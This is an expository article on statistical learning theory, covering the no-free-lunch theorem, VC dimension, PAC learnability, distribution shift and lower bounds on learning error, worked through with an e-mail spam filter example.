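# Worst-case distributions and out-of-distribution failure: what a learner with a finite sample can and cannot guarantee

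## Learning from a finite sample: the setting and its terms

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of what a computer program can infer from examples. According to von Luxburg and Schölkopf's *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), the field began in Russia in the 1960s, with both a practical aim and the philosophical aim of finding out what allows anyone to draw valid conclusions from data. Some of its theorems guarantee that a method will do well once it has enough examples. Others show that no method can do well under certain conditions, and these are harder to interpret because many methods do well in practice.

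If a program learns from a fixed number of examples, how large an error must it make on at least one source of data, even when a perfect rule for that source exists? How does this fit with theorems that guarantee eventual success on every source? What can we still guarantee when the inputs come from a different source than the examples?

### A filter and eight kinds of message

Suppose an e-mail filter checks each message for three warning signs: a link, a mention of money, and a sender who is a stranger. Each sign is either present or absent, so there are eight possible combinations. These make up the *domain*, the set of possible inputs. The domain's size, N, is 8 here, but with twenty signs it would exceed a million. A *label* is one of two verdicts, spam or legitimate.

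A *distribution*, D, gives each input a probability. For a filter, this is how often each kind of message arrives in a particular mailbox. One mailbox might receive all eight kinds equally often. For now, the correct labels follow a fixed function that the filter is not given. A message is spam exactly when it shows at least two warning signs.

The *sample* consists of m messages drawn independently from D, each with its correct label. A *learner* is a rule, possibly randomized, that takes the sample and returns a *predictor*, a function that assigns a label to every input in the domain. Here the learner is the training procedure and the predictor is the finished filter. The *error* of a predictor is the probability that it gives the wrong label to an input drawn from D.

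The independence assumption does not hold for every sample. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf accept it for a large collection of digits handwritten by many different people, but reject it for drug discovery, where laboratories can afford to test only a few compounds and choose them carefully. The assumption also fails for a filter whose users report only the messages that annoy them.

The simplest learner memorizes its sample. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, in *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014), describe a filter that stores every message its user has marked as spam and throws out only new messages that match one of them. Suppose all eight kinds of message are equally common and the sample contains three messages: one with a link and a mention of money (spam), one with a link alone (legitimate), and one with no signs (legitimate). The filter makes no mistakes on these three, but it lets through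 the three kinds of spam that were not in the sample, so its error is 3/8.

A second learner considers only rules of the form "flag a message if it shows at least t signs". Only t = 2 fits the sample, and that rule happens to be correct on all eight kinds of message, so its error is 0.

The counting filter's advantage depends on a fact outside the sample. If the correct rule had been "spam exactly when a message has a link and mentions money", the three messages would have had the same labels and both learners would have returned the same predictors. But the memorizing filter would have been wrong on one of the eight kinds of message, and the counting filter on two. A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it prefer some predictors to others that fit the sample equally well. The no-free-lunch theorem starts from the fact that different rules can fit the same sample. By the theorem,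 every learner has some distribution it handles badly at any sample size below half the domain.

### Classes of functions and VC dimension

The counting learner chose from a *class of functions*, a set of allowed predictors. Its class has five members, one for each t from 0 (flag everything) to 4 (flag nothing). The class of all functions on the eight kinds has 2⁸ = 256 members.

A distribution, together with its labels, is *realizable* by a class if some function in the class makes no errors on it. The "at least two signs" mailbox is realizable by the counting rules. The "link and money" mailbox is not, though it is realizable by the class of all functions.

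In practice, people who label messages by hand make mistakes, and sometimes the recorded facts do not settle the label. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf use the example of guessing a person's sex from their height. If 60 percent of people 1.70 metres tall are men, every predictor errs on at least 40 percent of people of that height. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) treats a fixed labelling function as a special case, in which one label has probability 1 at each input, and calls theories that assume such a function oversimplified. A proof that learners fail is stronger in the special case, though, because if the class contains a flawless predictor, neither noise nor the lack of a good predictor can explain the failure.

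The *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures how freely the functions in a class can vary. It is the size, d, of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For the counting rules, d = 1. They can give any single kind of message either verdict, since t = 0 flags it and t = 4 passes it. They cannot label two kinds in every possible way, because no counting rule flags the message with fewer signs while passing the one with more, and messages with equally many signs always get the same verdict. For the class of all functions, d = 8, the size of the whole domain.

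A class can contain infinitely many functions and still have a small VC dimension. If the filter counts links with no upper limit and flags messages at or above some threshold, there are infinitely many possible rules, but d is still 1. If the rules instead flag messages whose number of links lies between two limits, d rises to 2. It is not 3 because, given messages with one, five and nine links, no such rule flags the first and last but passes the middle one. The VC dimension can also differ from the number of adjustable quantities. Some classes of rules built from a sine wave have infinite VC dimension even though only the wave's frequency can be adjusted.

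The quantity is useful because of a consequence of its definition. If a class can label a set of inputs in every possible way, and all we know about the correct function is that it belongs to the class, then the labels of some inputs in the set give no information about the labels of the rest.

### Three questions about one predictor

So far, the filter has been used on the same mailbox that supplied its examples. Suppose instead that it learns from one mailbox and is used on another. The *training distribution* P produces the sample, and the predictor's performance is measured on the *test distribution* Q. When the two are the same, we still write D.

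The correct rule is again "at least two signs". Suppose a learner returns the predictor "flag a message if it has a link and mentions money", which ignores the sender. It is wrong on two kinds of message, both from strangers: those that have a link but don't mention money, and those that mention money but have no link. The examples came from a company's internal mailbox, where these two kinds together make up 1 percent of the mail.

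A sample of 50 examples contains neither of the two kinds about six times in ten (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605), and in that case the predictor fits the sample perfectly. It errs on 1 percent of new messages from the same mailbox. It errs on 40 percent of messages at the company's public enquiries address, where strangers write most of the mail, if the two kinds make up, say, 40 percent of it.

Each of these figures requires different evidence. Anyone with the sample can count the mistakes on it. Nobody knows P exactly, so the error under P has to be estimated from fresh labelled messages from P that the learner has not seen. Messages from P alone, however many there are, can't reveal the error under Q, because they don't show how often Q produces the two bad kinds.

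Classical learning theory studies generalization from the sample to new inputs from the same distribution. It assumes that P and Q are equal, which rarely holds in practice, according to *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026). Generalization to inputs from a different distribution is called out-of-distribution generalization.

### Distribution shift

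*Distribution shift* is any difference between P and Q. It is *covariate shift* when only the frequencies of the inputs differ and the labelling rule stays the same, as it does between the two mailboxes. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) credits the notion of covariate shift to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. A standard example of distribution shift, from *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), is a vision model that learns from daytime images and then has to work at night. The same paper points out that even in the same hospital, a cleaning robot and a medical delivery robot will meet different distributions because they do different jobs.

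*Distribution Matching for Graph Quantification Under Structural Covariate Shift* (2026) describes two other kinds of shift besides covariate shift. In prior probability shift, the proportion of each label changes, but the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same. This happens when researchers fix the numbers of infected and healthy patients in a study in advance, then apply the results to the general population. In concept shift, the labels change meaning. For example, whether a newspaper article counts as local or world news depends on where the reader lives, and one office may treat as spam a newsletter that another office wants.

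Concept shift makes failure too easy to be informative. If Q reverses every label, a predictor with no errors under P is always wrong under Q. Covariate shift rules this out because the correct labelling function remains correct under Q. The question is then whether a sample from P gives the learner enough information to find that function.

It is still an assumption, and people make it partly for convenience. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) attributes the popularity of covariate shift and prior probability shift to their intuitive appeal and the manageable computations they allow. In the setting of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, the data alone are not enough to tell which of the two has occurred.

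### What a guarantee promises, and in what order

When training and test inputs both come from D, the theory mostly uses two definitions of success. Both require a guarantee that holds for every distribution.

A class is *PAC learnable* ("probably approximately correct") if some learner can meet every error tolerance ε > 0 and failure probability δ > 0 given enough data. For each ε and δ, there must be a single sample size that suffices for every distribution the class can realize, so that with any sample at least that large, the learner's error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. A learner is *universally consistent* if, on every fixed distribution, its error approaches the best possible as the sample size m grows.

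Written side by side, with "works" standing for "brings the learner within ε of the best possible error, with probability at least 1 − δ", the difference is a matter of order:

- PAC learnability: for every ε and δ there is an m that works for every realizable D.
- Universal consistency: for every D, and for every ε and δ, there is an m that works for that D.

The PAC guarantee is *uniform*, because one sample size serves all distributions. A vendor whose mail filter meets the PAC definition could state the required number of examples without knowing anything about a customer's mail, provided that some rule in the class labels that mail correctly. Universal consistency is a *non-uniform* guarantee, because the sample size may depend on the unknown distribution. The vendor of a universally consistent filter can promise only that some finite number of examples will be enough for a given customer,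 and neither of them knows that number.

### Who the adversary is

A uniform guarantee must hold even on the least favourable distribution, so the way to refute one is to look for that distribution. Writers often describe this search as a game against an adversary. The learner and the sample size are fixed first. The adversary, who knows both, then picks a distribution and a labelling function from the allowed class. The sample is drawn at random after that, and the adversary cannot control which examples are drawn. If the learner is randomized, the adversary knows the probabilities it uses but not the outcomes of its random choices. The distribution the adversary picks is called a *worst-case distribution*.

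"The adversary picks a bad distribution" means only that, for each learner and each sample size m, a bad distribution exists; no actual opponent is needed. The dependence on both matters because, as Sutherland (2025) stresses in *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch*, a learner that fails on a distribution at one sample size may succeed on it at a larger one, and there need not be any single distribution on which it keeps failing however large m grows.

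In computer security, "adversarial" usually refers instead to an attacker who *perturbs an input*, altering a message after training to get it past the filter, for instance by spelling "money" with a zero. The filter's error on ordinary mail may still be tiny. If enough spammers copy the trick, the altered messages make up a noticeable share of the mail and shift the test distribution, but an attack on a single message doesn't require such a shift.

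An attacker who *poisons the data* acts earlier and corrupts the sample, perhaps by opening accounts and marking his own spam as legitimate. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a related case, in which a spammer tries to mislead the filter's designer, and treat it as learning from an adversarial "teacher". Under the worst-case distribution, by contrast, every message in the sample is a genuine draw and every label is correct, so checking the sample for forged examples would not protect the designer.

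## The theorem: every learner has a distribution on which it fails

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David state the no-free-lunch theorem for problems with two labels, 0 and 1, on a domain that may be finite or infinite. For any learner and any m smaller than half the number of inputs, there is a distribution D with these two properties:

- Some function f from the domain to {0, 1} has error 0 under D.
- With probability at least 1/7 over the draw of the m examples, the learner returns a predictor whose error under D is at least 1/8.

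The 1/7 is the minimum probability that a sample leads to a predictor with an error of at least 1/8. Suppose 700 companies receive mail drawn from D, and each uses the same learner to train a filter on its own m messages. On average, at least 100 of them will get a filter that mislabels an eighth or more of their mail.

Because f makes no errors, the failure is the learner's own. A different learner, one that ignores its sample and always returns f, has error 0 under D. (It has a bad distribution too: reverse every label and it is always wrong.)

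### The proof

We choose any 2m inputs from the domain and give each probability 1/(2m), so no other input occurs. We label each input by flipping a fair coin, which makes all 2²ᵐ possible labellings equally likely. We then draw the sample, run the learner, and draw one new input to test the predictor.

A sample of m draws contains at most m different inputs. At least m of the 2m inputs are therefore missing from the sample, and the new input is one of them with probability at least 1/2.

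For any input v missing from the sample, the labellings can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only at v. Both labellings in a pair therefore produce the same sample, and the learner returns the same predictor for both. The label that predictor gives to v is right for one labelling and wrong for the other, so the learner's error at v, averaged over all labellings, is exactly 1/2.

The learner may make no mistakes on inputs in the sample, so we count its error there as zero. The average error over the coin flips, the samples and the new inputs is then at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

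Each labelling has a mean error, taken over all the samples it could produce, and the average of these 2²ᵐ means is at least 1/4. They can't all be smaller than their average, so at least one labelling has a mean error of 1/4 or more. That labelling is the f of the theorem. Sutherland identifies this step as the probabilistic method, which people often attribute to the mathematician Paul Erdős. The method shows that an object with some property exists by choosing one at random and showing that the property holds on average.

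The method doesn't identify the bad labelling. A computer could find it for m = 10 by trying all 2²⁰ labellings, about a million, but for m = 100 there are about 10⁶⁰, which is too many to try.

It remains to turn a mean into a probability. Markov's inequality limits how often a quantity can be much larger than its mean. Here we need the reverse, a guarantee that the error is large reasonably often, and we can get one because an error never exceeds 1. Let q be the probability that the error is more than 1/8. When it is, it is at most 1, and otherwise it is at most 1/8, so

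1/4 ≤ mean error ≤ q × 1 + (1 − q) × 1/8.

Solving for q gives q ≥ (1/4 − 1/8) / (7/8) = 1/7, which completes the proof.

The pair 1/8 and 1/7 is one of many possible choices, since a lower threshold for the error gives a higher probability of exceeding it. Hazan (2019), in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization*, states the theorem for a domain of exactly 2m inputs, with 1/10 as both the error threshold and the probability. For that threshold, the same calculation gives a probability of 1/6. Sharper constants require a closer count of the inputs missing from the sample.

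### Four inputs and two examples

The argument is easy to check by hand with four inputs and two examples. The theorem as stated requires m to be less than half the domain size, and here it is exactly half, but the proof still works because it needs only 2m inputs, which is four.

The first learner works like the memorizing filter: it returns 0 for every input that is not in its sample.

Two draws miss a given input with probability (3/4)² = 9/16. If coin flips decide the labels, the learner is wrong half the time on an input it hasn't seen, so its average error is 1/2 × 9/16 = 9/32, or about 0.28. This is slightly more than the 1/4 in the proof because the two draws sometimes coincide and miss three inputs instead of two.

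If all four inputs have the label 1, this learner is wrong on every input missing from its sample. Its error is therefore 1/2 if the two draws differ and 3/4 if they coincide. Both values are far above the theorem's lower bound.

The second learner also memorizes its examples. If both examples have the same label, it returns that label for all other inputs, and if they differ, it returns 0. It makes no mistakes when all four inputs have the label 1. When two inputs have the label 0 and two have the label 1, its error is 1/2 if the examples' labels agree and 1/4 if they don't. The table gives the mean error of both learners for every kind of labelling.

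| Inputs with label 1 | Number of labellings | Mean error, always 0 on missing inputs | Mean error, copies the examples when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Average over all 16 | | 0.28 | 0.28 |

A third learner might flip a coin for each missing input. Its mean error is 9/32 on each of the 16 labellings. No learner does better in the worst case, because every learner's mean error averages at least 9/32 over the labellings and so must be at least 9/32 on one of them.

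In the 1990s, David Wolpert published an older group of no-free-lunch theorems about the equal averages in the bottom row. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) explain in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Wolpert counted errors only on inputs outside the sample and gave every possible labelling the same weight. Every learner then has an expected error of 1/2, and he concluded that "all learning algorithms are equivalent". Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that the equal weights have no justification, and that choosing them amounts to assuming that learning is impossible.

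That objection doesn't apply to Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's theorem. They use equal weights only to find f, and the theorem itself contains no assumption about which labellings are common in the world. Its conclusion is weaker for the same reason, since it establishes only that a bad labelling exists for each learner and sample size, not that anyone will encounter it.

### Why randomizing does not help

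In the proof, the 2m inputs and their probabilities depend only on m. Only the adversary's choice among the 2²ᵐ labellings depends on the learner. In the example, "all 1" is the worst labelling for the first learner and among the best for the second.

The sample size matters just as much. If the first two learners receive 20 examples from the same four inputs instead of two, each input is missing from the sample with probability (3/4)²⁰, and their mean error is at most 0.3 percent on every labelling. The adversary needs 40 inputs to defeat them at m = 20 by this construction.

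*Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (2026) uses the theorem in this form to show that, for a class of unbounded capacity, no sample size is enough to meet a certain guarantee on all distributions. The bad distribution changes with the sample size, so the result does not rule out a non-uniform guarantee.

A learner might try to avoid the worst case by choosing at random, as a rock-paper-scissors player does to keep an opponent from predicting the next move. A randomized learner is equivalent to a deterministic learner picked at random. Each deterministic learner has a bad labelling, but these labellings may differ, and the adversary has to choose one before the learner is picked. So applying the finished theorem to each deterministic learner separately isn't enough to cover randomized learners.

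The proof avoids this difficulty by averaging over labellings before choosing one. For every outcome of the lottery, the average error over labellings is at least 1/4, so it is still at least 1/4 when we also average over the lottery. Some single labelling must then have a mean error of at least 1/4, with the learner's own randomness included. The probability of 1/7 now refers to the sample and the lottery together. Randomizing can spread the errors more evenly over the labellings, as the coin-flipping learner does.

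### The version for a class of functions

So far the adversary could give the 2m inputs any labels. Suppose instead that the correct labels must come from a function in a given class. If the class can label some set of 2m inputs in every possible way, the same proof works. So if the class has VC dimension d, then for every learner and every m up to d/2, there is a distribution that the class can realize and on which the learner's error is more than 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

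Sutherland states this version for learners that return a member of the class. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David allow any predictor, and the result is just as strong because the proof doesn't depend on whether the predictor is in the class. A learner therefore can't avoid the theorem by returning a function outside the class.

For the class of all functions on the eight kinds of e-mail, d is 8, so the theorem covers samples of up to four messages. For the rules that flag a message with at least t warning signs, d is 1, so m would have to be at most 1/2 and the theorem doesn't apply to any nonempty sample.

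At the other extreme, a class of infinite VC dimension is not PAC learnable. If it were, there would be a learner and a sample size m that gave an error of at most 1/10 with probability at least 9/10 on every realizable distribution. But however large m is, the class can label some set of 2m inputs in every possible way, so for every learner there is a realizable distribution on which its error is above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, which contradicts the guarantee.

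So nobody can PAC learn the class of all functions on an infinite domain, or the class of rules built from a sine wave.

Conversely, every class of finite VC dimension is PAC learnable. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call the two directions together the fundamental theorem of statistical learning, and they use the no-free-lunch theorem to prove one direction. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) instead presents the no-free-lunch theorem as a consequence of the fundamental theorem. That approach is quicker, but it shows only that no learner works for all functions on an infinite domain. The figures 1/8 and 1/7, and the case of a finite domain, come from the direct proof.

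### A machine-checked proof

Hirata (2025), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, translated the textbook's proof into the language of Isabelle, a proof assistant (a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules). The pairing of labellings, which takes a few lines in the book, needed its own lemma.

The formal statement includes conditions that the book leaves unstated. Hirata requires m to be greater than 0, because with m = 0 there are no 2m inputs to choose. This excludes little, since a deterministic learner without data always returns the same predictor, which is wrong everywhere if the true labels are the opposite of its predictions. He also requires the learner to be measurable, so that its error has a well-defined probability. His formal statement covers only deterministic learners, so the randomized case still depends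 on the ordinary written proof.

Other results in learning theory also have machine-checked proofs. According to the survey in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025), Bagnall and Stewart used the proof assistant Rocq in 2019 to prove a positive guarantee, that for a finite class of functions and a large enough sample, the error on the sample is probably close to the true error. They used this guarantee to certify the performance of small neural networks. *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* (2026) uses another proof assistant, Lean 4, to check a lower bound for problems with more than two labels, but assumes one lemma without proof. Such checks nearly eliminate the chance of a mistake in the derivation, but they don't show whether the premises fit a particular use.

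### What happens when a premise changes

The theorem uses 0–1 loss, which counts each wrong label as one error. Suppose instead that a predictor may return any number between 0 and 1, and its loss is the squared distance from the true label. For an input missing from the sample, predicting 1/2 has a loss of 1/4 whichever label is correct, whereas predicting 0 or 1 has an average loss of 1/2 over the two possible labels.

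Learners therefore no longer all have the same average loss, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald warn that Wolpert's theorems need not hold for other ways of measuring loss. The impossibility result still holds, but with a smaller bound. Every prediction on an input missing from the sample has an average loss of at least 1/4, so some labelling forces a mean loss of at least 1/8.

The lower bound on the learner's average error is higher when there are more than two labels. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows by counting that, among the functions that fit a given set of observations, every label is equally common at any unobserved input. With k labels, a prediction at such an input is therefore right for only one in k of these functions. The average error in the proof becomes at least (1/2)(1 − 1/k), which is 0.45 for the ten digits.

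Their example has 19 inputs and 19 possible values, both numbered from 0 to 18. The observations are f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. Most people would guess that f(0) = 0, but only one in 19 of the functions that fit the observations has that value. The function f(x) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, computed modulo 19, also fits all three but gives f(0) = 9.

The proof requires only that at least m inputs are missing from the sample and that the labels of those inputs are unrelated to the sample, so the sampling need not be independent. A laboratory that chooses which m compounds to test satisfies both conditions, even if it looks at each result before choosing the next compound. Choosing the compounds helps only by avoiding repeats. In the four-input example, choosing two different inputs lowers the average error from 9/32 to 1/4.

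A sample helps more if its composition reveals labels. Suppose users report every kind of spam they receive and never report anything else. Any kind of message missing from the reports must then be legitimate, so the filter can label it correctly. The pairing argument fails here because an input's absence from the sample reveals its label.

The domain also has to be large enough for a sample of size m. With eight kinds of message, the theorem covers samples of up to three, though its proof also works for four. Realistic domains are much larger. There are 2⁶⁴ black-and-white images of only 8 by 8 pixels, about 18 billion billion, and no training set will ever contain half of them. The bad distribution uses only 2m inputs, so the size of the rest of the domain doesn't matter.

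The theorem still applies when people tune a learner on earlier tasks, as they do in practice, because the tuning is then part of the learner. Ebtekar and colleagues treat the choice of inductive bias as a learning problem itself, in which each task is an input and its entire labelling function is that input's label. The same counting argument shows that, among all possible sequences of tasks that fit the earlier ones, every function appears equally often as the next task's labelling function.

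Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw a milder lesson from the no-free-lunch results, which they read as showing that there is no universal "data-only" learner, meaning one that takes only a sample. Many standard methods also take a class of functions supplied by the user, and we can ask whether such a method does as well as possible given that class. This seems right, but it makes the user responsible for choosing a suitable class. Once the class is fixed, the method and the class together are a data-only learner, which has its own bad distribution. To guard against that distribution, the user relies on the assumption that the correct labelling is in the class or close to a function in it.

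That assumption can help a great deal. Suppose each message has a real-valued suspicion score, and the correct rule flags every message at or above some unknown threshold. The learner sets its own threshold anywhere between the highest score of a legitimate message in its sample and the lowest score of a spam message. It then misclassifies only messages whose scores fall between its threshold and the true one.

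Consider two ranges of scores, one just above the true threshold and one just below, each with probability ε. If the sample contains a score from each range, the error is at most ε. A sample of m scores misses a given range with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm), so the error exceeds ε with probability at most 2e^(−εm). For ε = 1/8 and m = 30, this is less than 5 percent, whatever the distribution of scores.

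The domain here is infinite, so without the restriction to thresholds, for every sample size there would be a labelling on which the learner fails. With 30 examples, this learner can fail only on labellings that switch more than once as the score rises, or that switch in the wrong direction.

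## How large the forced error is, and how likely

An error of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7 understates how badly every learner does on its worst distribution. These figures would allow a learner to return a perfect predictor six times out of seven, but no learner does that well there. The figures come from a short proof and can be improved, because the proof uses only 2m inputs, although the domain may be far larger, and derives the probability of failure from the mean error alone.

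### Errors close to one half

The *missing mass* is the probability that a new input did not occur in the sample. If coin flips decide the labels, every learner is wrong half the time on such inputs. Its mean error, averaged over all labellings, is therefore at least half the expected missing mass, whether or not the inputs are equally likely.

The coin-flipping learner from the four-input example has this mean error on every labelling. So if we fix the inputs' probabilities and allow every labelling, the best learner's worst-case mean error is exactly half the expected missing mass.

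When N inputs are equally likely, m draws miss a given input with probability (1 − 1/N)ᵐ, and the average over labellings is at least

(1/2)(1 − 1/N)ᵐ.

For N = 2m, the earlier proof gave 1/4. The table gives approximate values for large m.

| Equally likely inputs | Expected missing mass | Mean error, averaged over labellings |
|---|---|---|
| 2m | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 10m | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 100m | 0.99 | 0.495 |

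Since (1 − 1/N)ᵐ is at least 1 − m/N, a domain with fifty times as many inputs as the learner has examples is enough to force a mean error of at least 0.49. For instance, an e-mail filter that checks for 33 warning signs distinguishes about 8.6 billion kinds of message. Even if its learner receives 100 million examples, its mean error will be above 0.49 on some mailbox that another function labels perfectly.

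This stronger form is older than the textbook version with 1/8 and 1/7. Devroye (1982), in *Any Discrimination Rule Can Have an Arbitrarily Bad Probability of Error*, showed that for every learner and every sample size there are realizable distributions on which the expected error is as close to 1/2 as we like. The bound can't be raised above 1/2, because a learner that guesses by coin flip has an expected error of 1/2 on every distribution. With ten labels instead of two, the same argument forces expected errors close to 0.9.

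### Why the failure is almost certain

If the mean error is μ, the reversed Markov inequality from the earlier proof implies that the error exceeds a threshold t with probability at least (μ − t)/(1 − t). *Overfitting has a limitation* (Suzuki and Wang, 2025) states this trade-off for any threshold and any number of labels.

A larger domain doesn't improve this method's bound much. Even with μ = 1/2, the method only shows that the probability of an error of at least 1/8 is at least 3/7, because the mean would also be 1/2 if the error were about 1/8 on four samples out of seven and 1 on the other three. To rule out such extremes, we need to look at how the errors arise.

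Suppose m = 1,000, N = 10,000, all inputs are equally likely, and each label is set by a fair coin flip. The sample misses at least 9,000 inputs. Given the sample and the predictor, the labels of the missing inputs are still fair coin flips, so the number of mistakes the predictor makes on them behaves like the number of heads in at least 9,000 tosses. With exactly 9,000 tosses, we expect 4,500 heads, with a standard deviation of about 47.

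For the error to be below 0.43, the predictor must make fewer than 4,300 mistakes, which is more than four standard deviations below the mean. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that a sum of independent, bounded quantities falls far from its mean. Here that probability is at most e^(−2 × 200²/9,000), which is less than 0.00014.

The average probability, over all labellings, that the learner's error is at least 0.43 is above 0.9998, so the probability must be at least that high for some labelling. At most 1.4 percent of labellings give the learner a 1 percent or greater chance of an error below 0.43.

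For every learner and every t > 0, some labelling of N equally likely inputs forces an error of at least 1/2 − m/(2N) − t with probability at least 1 − e^(−2t²N). If the domain is infinite, we can keep m fixed and let N grow, so the error approaches 1/2 and the probability approaches 1.

Even with the original 2m inputs, the probability of an error above 1/8, averaged over the labellings, is much higher than 1/7. With 100 examples and 200 inputs, an error of 1/8 or less would require at most 25 heads in 100 or more coin tosses, which has a probability below four in a million. In the example with four inputs and two examples, the probability of an error above 1/8 is 25/32.

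### When the sample outgrows the class

These calculations need many more inputs than examples. If the correct labels must come from a class of VC dimension d, the adversary can freely label at most d inputs, and a large sample may contain every one of them many times. For example, the class of rules that compare a weighted sum of 1,000 numerical features with a threshold has a VC dimension of 1,001. If 1,001 inputs are equally likely and m is 100,000, each appears about a hundred times in the sample.

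The adversary therefore makes most of the inputs rare. Sutherland proves that for every learner, every class with d ≥ 2 and every m > d/2, some realizable distribution forces an error above (d − 1)/(32m) with probability above 1/100. The construction has four steps.

1. Choose d inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Let ε = (d − 1)/(4m), and give one input probability 1 − ε. The other d − 1 inputs share the remaining ε equally.
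2. On average, a sample contains mε = (d − 1)/4 draws of rare inputs. With probability above 7 percent it contains at most twice that number, so at least half of the rare inputs are missing.
3. In that case the no-free-lunch theorem applies to the rare inputs. With probability at least 1/7, the predictor is wrong on at least an eighth of them.
4. The rare inputs have total probability ε, so the error on the whole distribution is at least ε/8 = (d − 1)/(32m). The probability of failure is above 0.07 × 1/7 = 0.01.

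For d = 1,001 and m = 100,000, the forced error is 1,000/3,200,000, or about three messages in ten thousand. Doubling the sample halves this bound.

The constants again understate the error that can be forced on the learner. The error is largest when each rare input has probability close to 1/m, because a much more common input would usually appear in the sample and a much rarer one would add little to the error. A sample of size m misses an input of probability 1/m about 37 percent of the time (1/e). If coin flips decide the labels, the mean error is then about (d − 1)/(2em), which is 0.0018 in the example and nearly six times the first figure. The number of mistakes on a thousand rare inputs also stays close to its average, so in the example some labelling gives an error above 0.001 with probability above 0.999.

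In *Lower Bounds in Pattern Recognition and Learning* (1995), Devroye and Lugosi attribute the constant 32 to a 1989 paper by Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, and the bound on the mean error to earlier work by Vapnik and Chervonenkis and by Haussler and colleagues. Their theorem replaces 32 with 12 and raises the probability of failure from 1/100 to 1/20, for samples of at least 15 examples.

In the proof, each rare input has probability 1/m, and a sample misses at least a sixth of these inputs with probability at least 1/10. When it does, the learner mislabels at least half of the missed inputs with probability at least 1/2. The learner therefore mislabels at least 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/12 of the rare inputs with probability at least 1/2 × 1/10 = 1/20.

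A separate argument shows how many examples high confidence requires. Suppose that two functions in the class disagree on one input of probability just above ε and agree on all the others that occur. A sample of m examples misses that input with probability close to (1 − ε)ᵐ, and the learner then has to guess between the two functions. For its error to exceed ε with probability less than δ, the learner needs roughly (1/ε) log(1/δ) examples when δ is small. Together, the two arguments give a lower bound on the error of order (d + log(1/δ))/m.

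As before, the worst distribution may be different for each m. Antos and Lugosi point out that the error can fall exponentially on every fixed distribution, even for some classes of infinite VC dimension.

The forced error also depends on whether the class contains a function that makes no errors. If it doesn't, we measure the learner's *excess error*, the amount by which its error exceeds that of the best function in the class. The adversary can then make each rare input's label 1 only slightly more often than 0, or the reverse, so that seeing the input a few times isn't enough to tell which prediction is better.

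The adversary can force an excess error of at least √(d/(320m)) with probability at least 1/64, according to a bound that Sutherland takes from a textbook by Mohri, Rostamizadeh and Talwalkar. In the example, that is about 0.0056, 18 times the first figure for the realizable case. Halving this bound takes four times as many examples. Devroye and Lugosi connect the two cases by showing that, for large enough samples, the forced excess error is proportional to √(L(d − 1)/m), where L is the error of the best function in the class. The forced excess error therefore grows with L, for L up to nearly 1/2.

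### How close a learner can come

The lower bound matters more because some learners come close to it. For a realizable distribution, the obvious method is to return any function in the class that fits the sample. According to *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026), Blumer and colleagues proved a guarantee for this method in 1989, but it required more examples than the lower bound by a logarithmic factor. That factor is unavoidable in general for learners that must return a member of the class. Hanneke, building on work by Simon, removed it in 2016 with a learner that may return a function outside the class.

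A simpler learner also works. It splits the sample into three equal parts, fits a function from the class to each part, and predicts by majority vote. The vote is wrong only where at least two of the functions are wrong. Each function's error may include the logarithmic factor, but any two functions share few mistakes because the three parts are independent.

Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, prove that with probability at least 1 − δ this learner's error is at most

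10⁷ × (d + log(1/δ))/m.

This has the same form as the lower bound, so nobody can improve on it by more than a constant factor. But the constant is so large that, for d = 1,001 and δ = 0.01, the guarantee drops below 1, the largest possible error, only when m passes ten billion. The two bounds settle how the worst-case error depends on d, m and δ, but for 100,000 examples the lower bound is 0.0018 and the upper bound guarantees nothing. The older bound for any function that fits the sample has much smaller constants and can be more useful at such sizes, despite its logarithmic factor.

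### Estimating the missing mass

The missing mass depends on the unknown distribution, but one can estimate it from the sample. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the problem to Alan Turing and Irving J. Good, who worked on it at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. Geneticists now use the missing mass to decide how many more genomes to sequence, since it measures how likely a new sample is to contain unobserved variants.

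The *Good-Turing estimate* is the number of inputs that occur exactly once in the sample, divided by m. If 300 of the 1,000 messages in a sample occur exactly once, the estimate is 0.30.

*Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) explains the estimate as a leave-one-out test, which sets aside each message in turn and checks whether its kind occurs among the other 999. If it doesn't, the message is new relative to the rest of the sample, just as a future message may be new relative to the whole sample. The new messages are exactly those whose kind occurs once in the sample. Their share is therefore an unbiased estimate of the expected missing mass for a sample of 999, which is nearly the same as for 1,000.

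Computing the estimate requires no labels. In the example, the estimated average error over all labellings is about 0.15 for any learner that makes no mistakes on inputs in its sample, so for each such learner some labelling must produce at least that much error.

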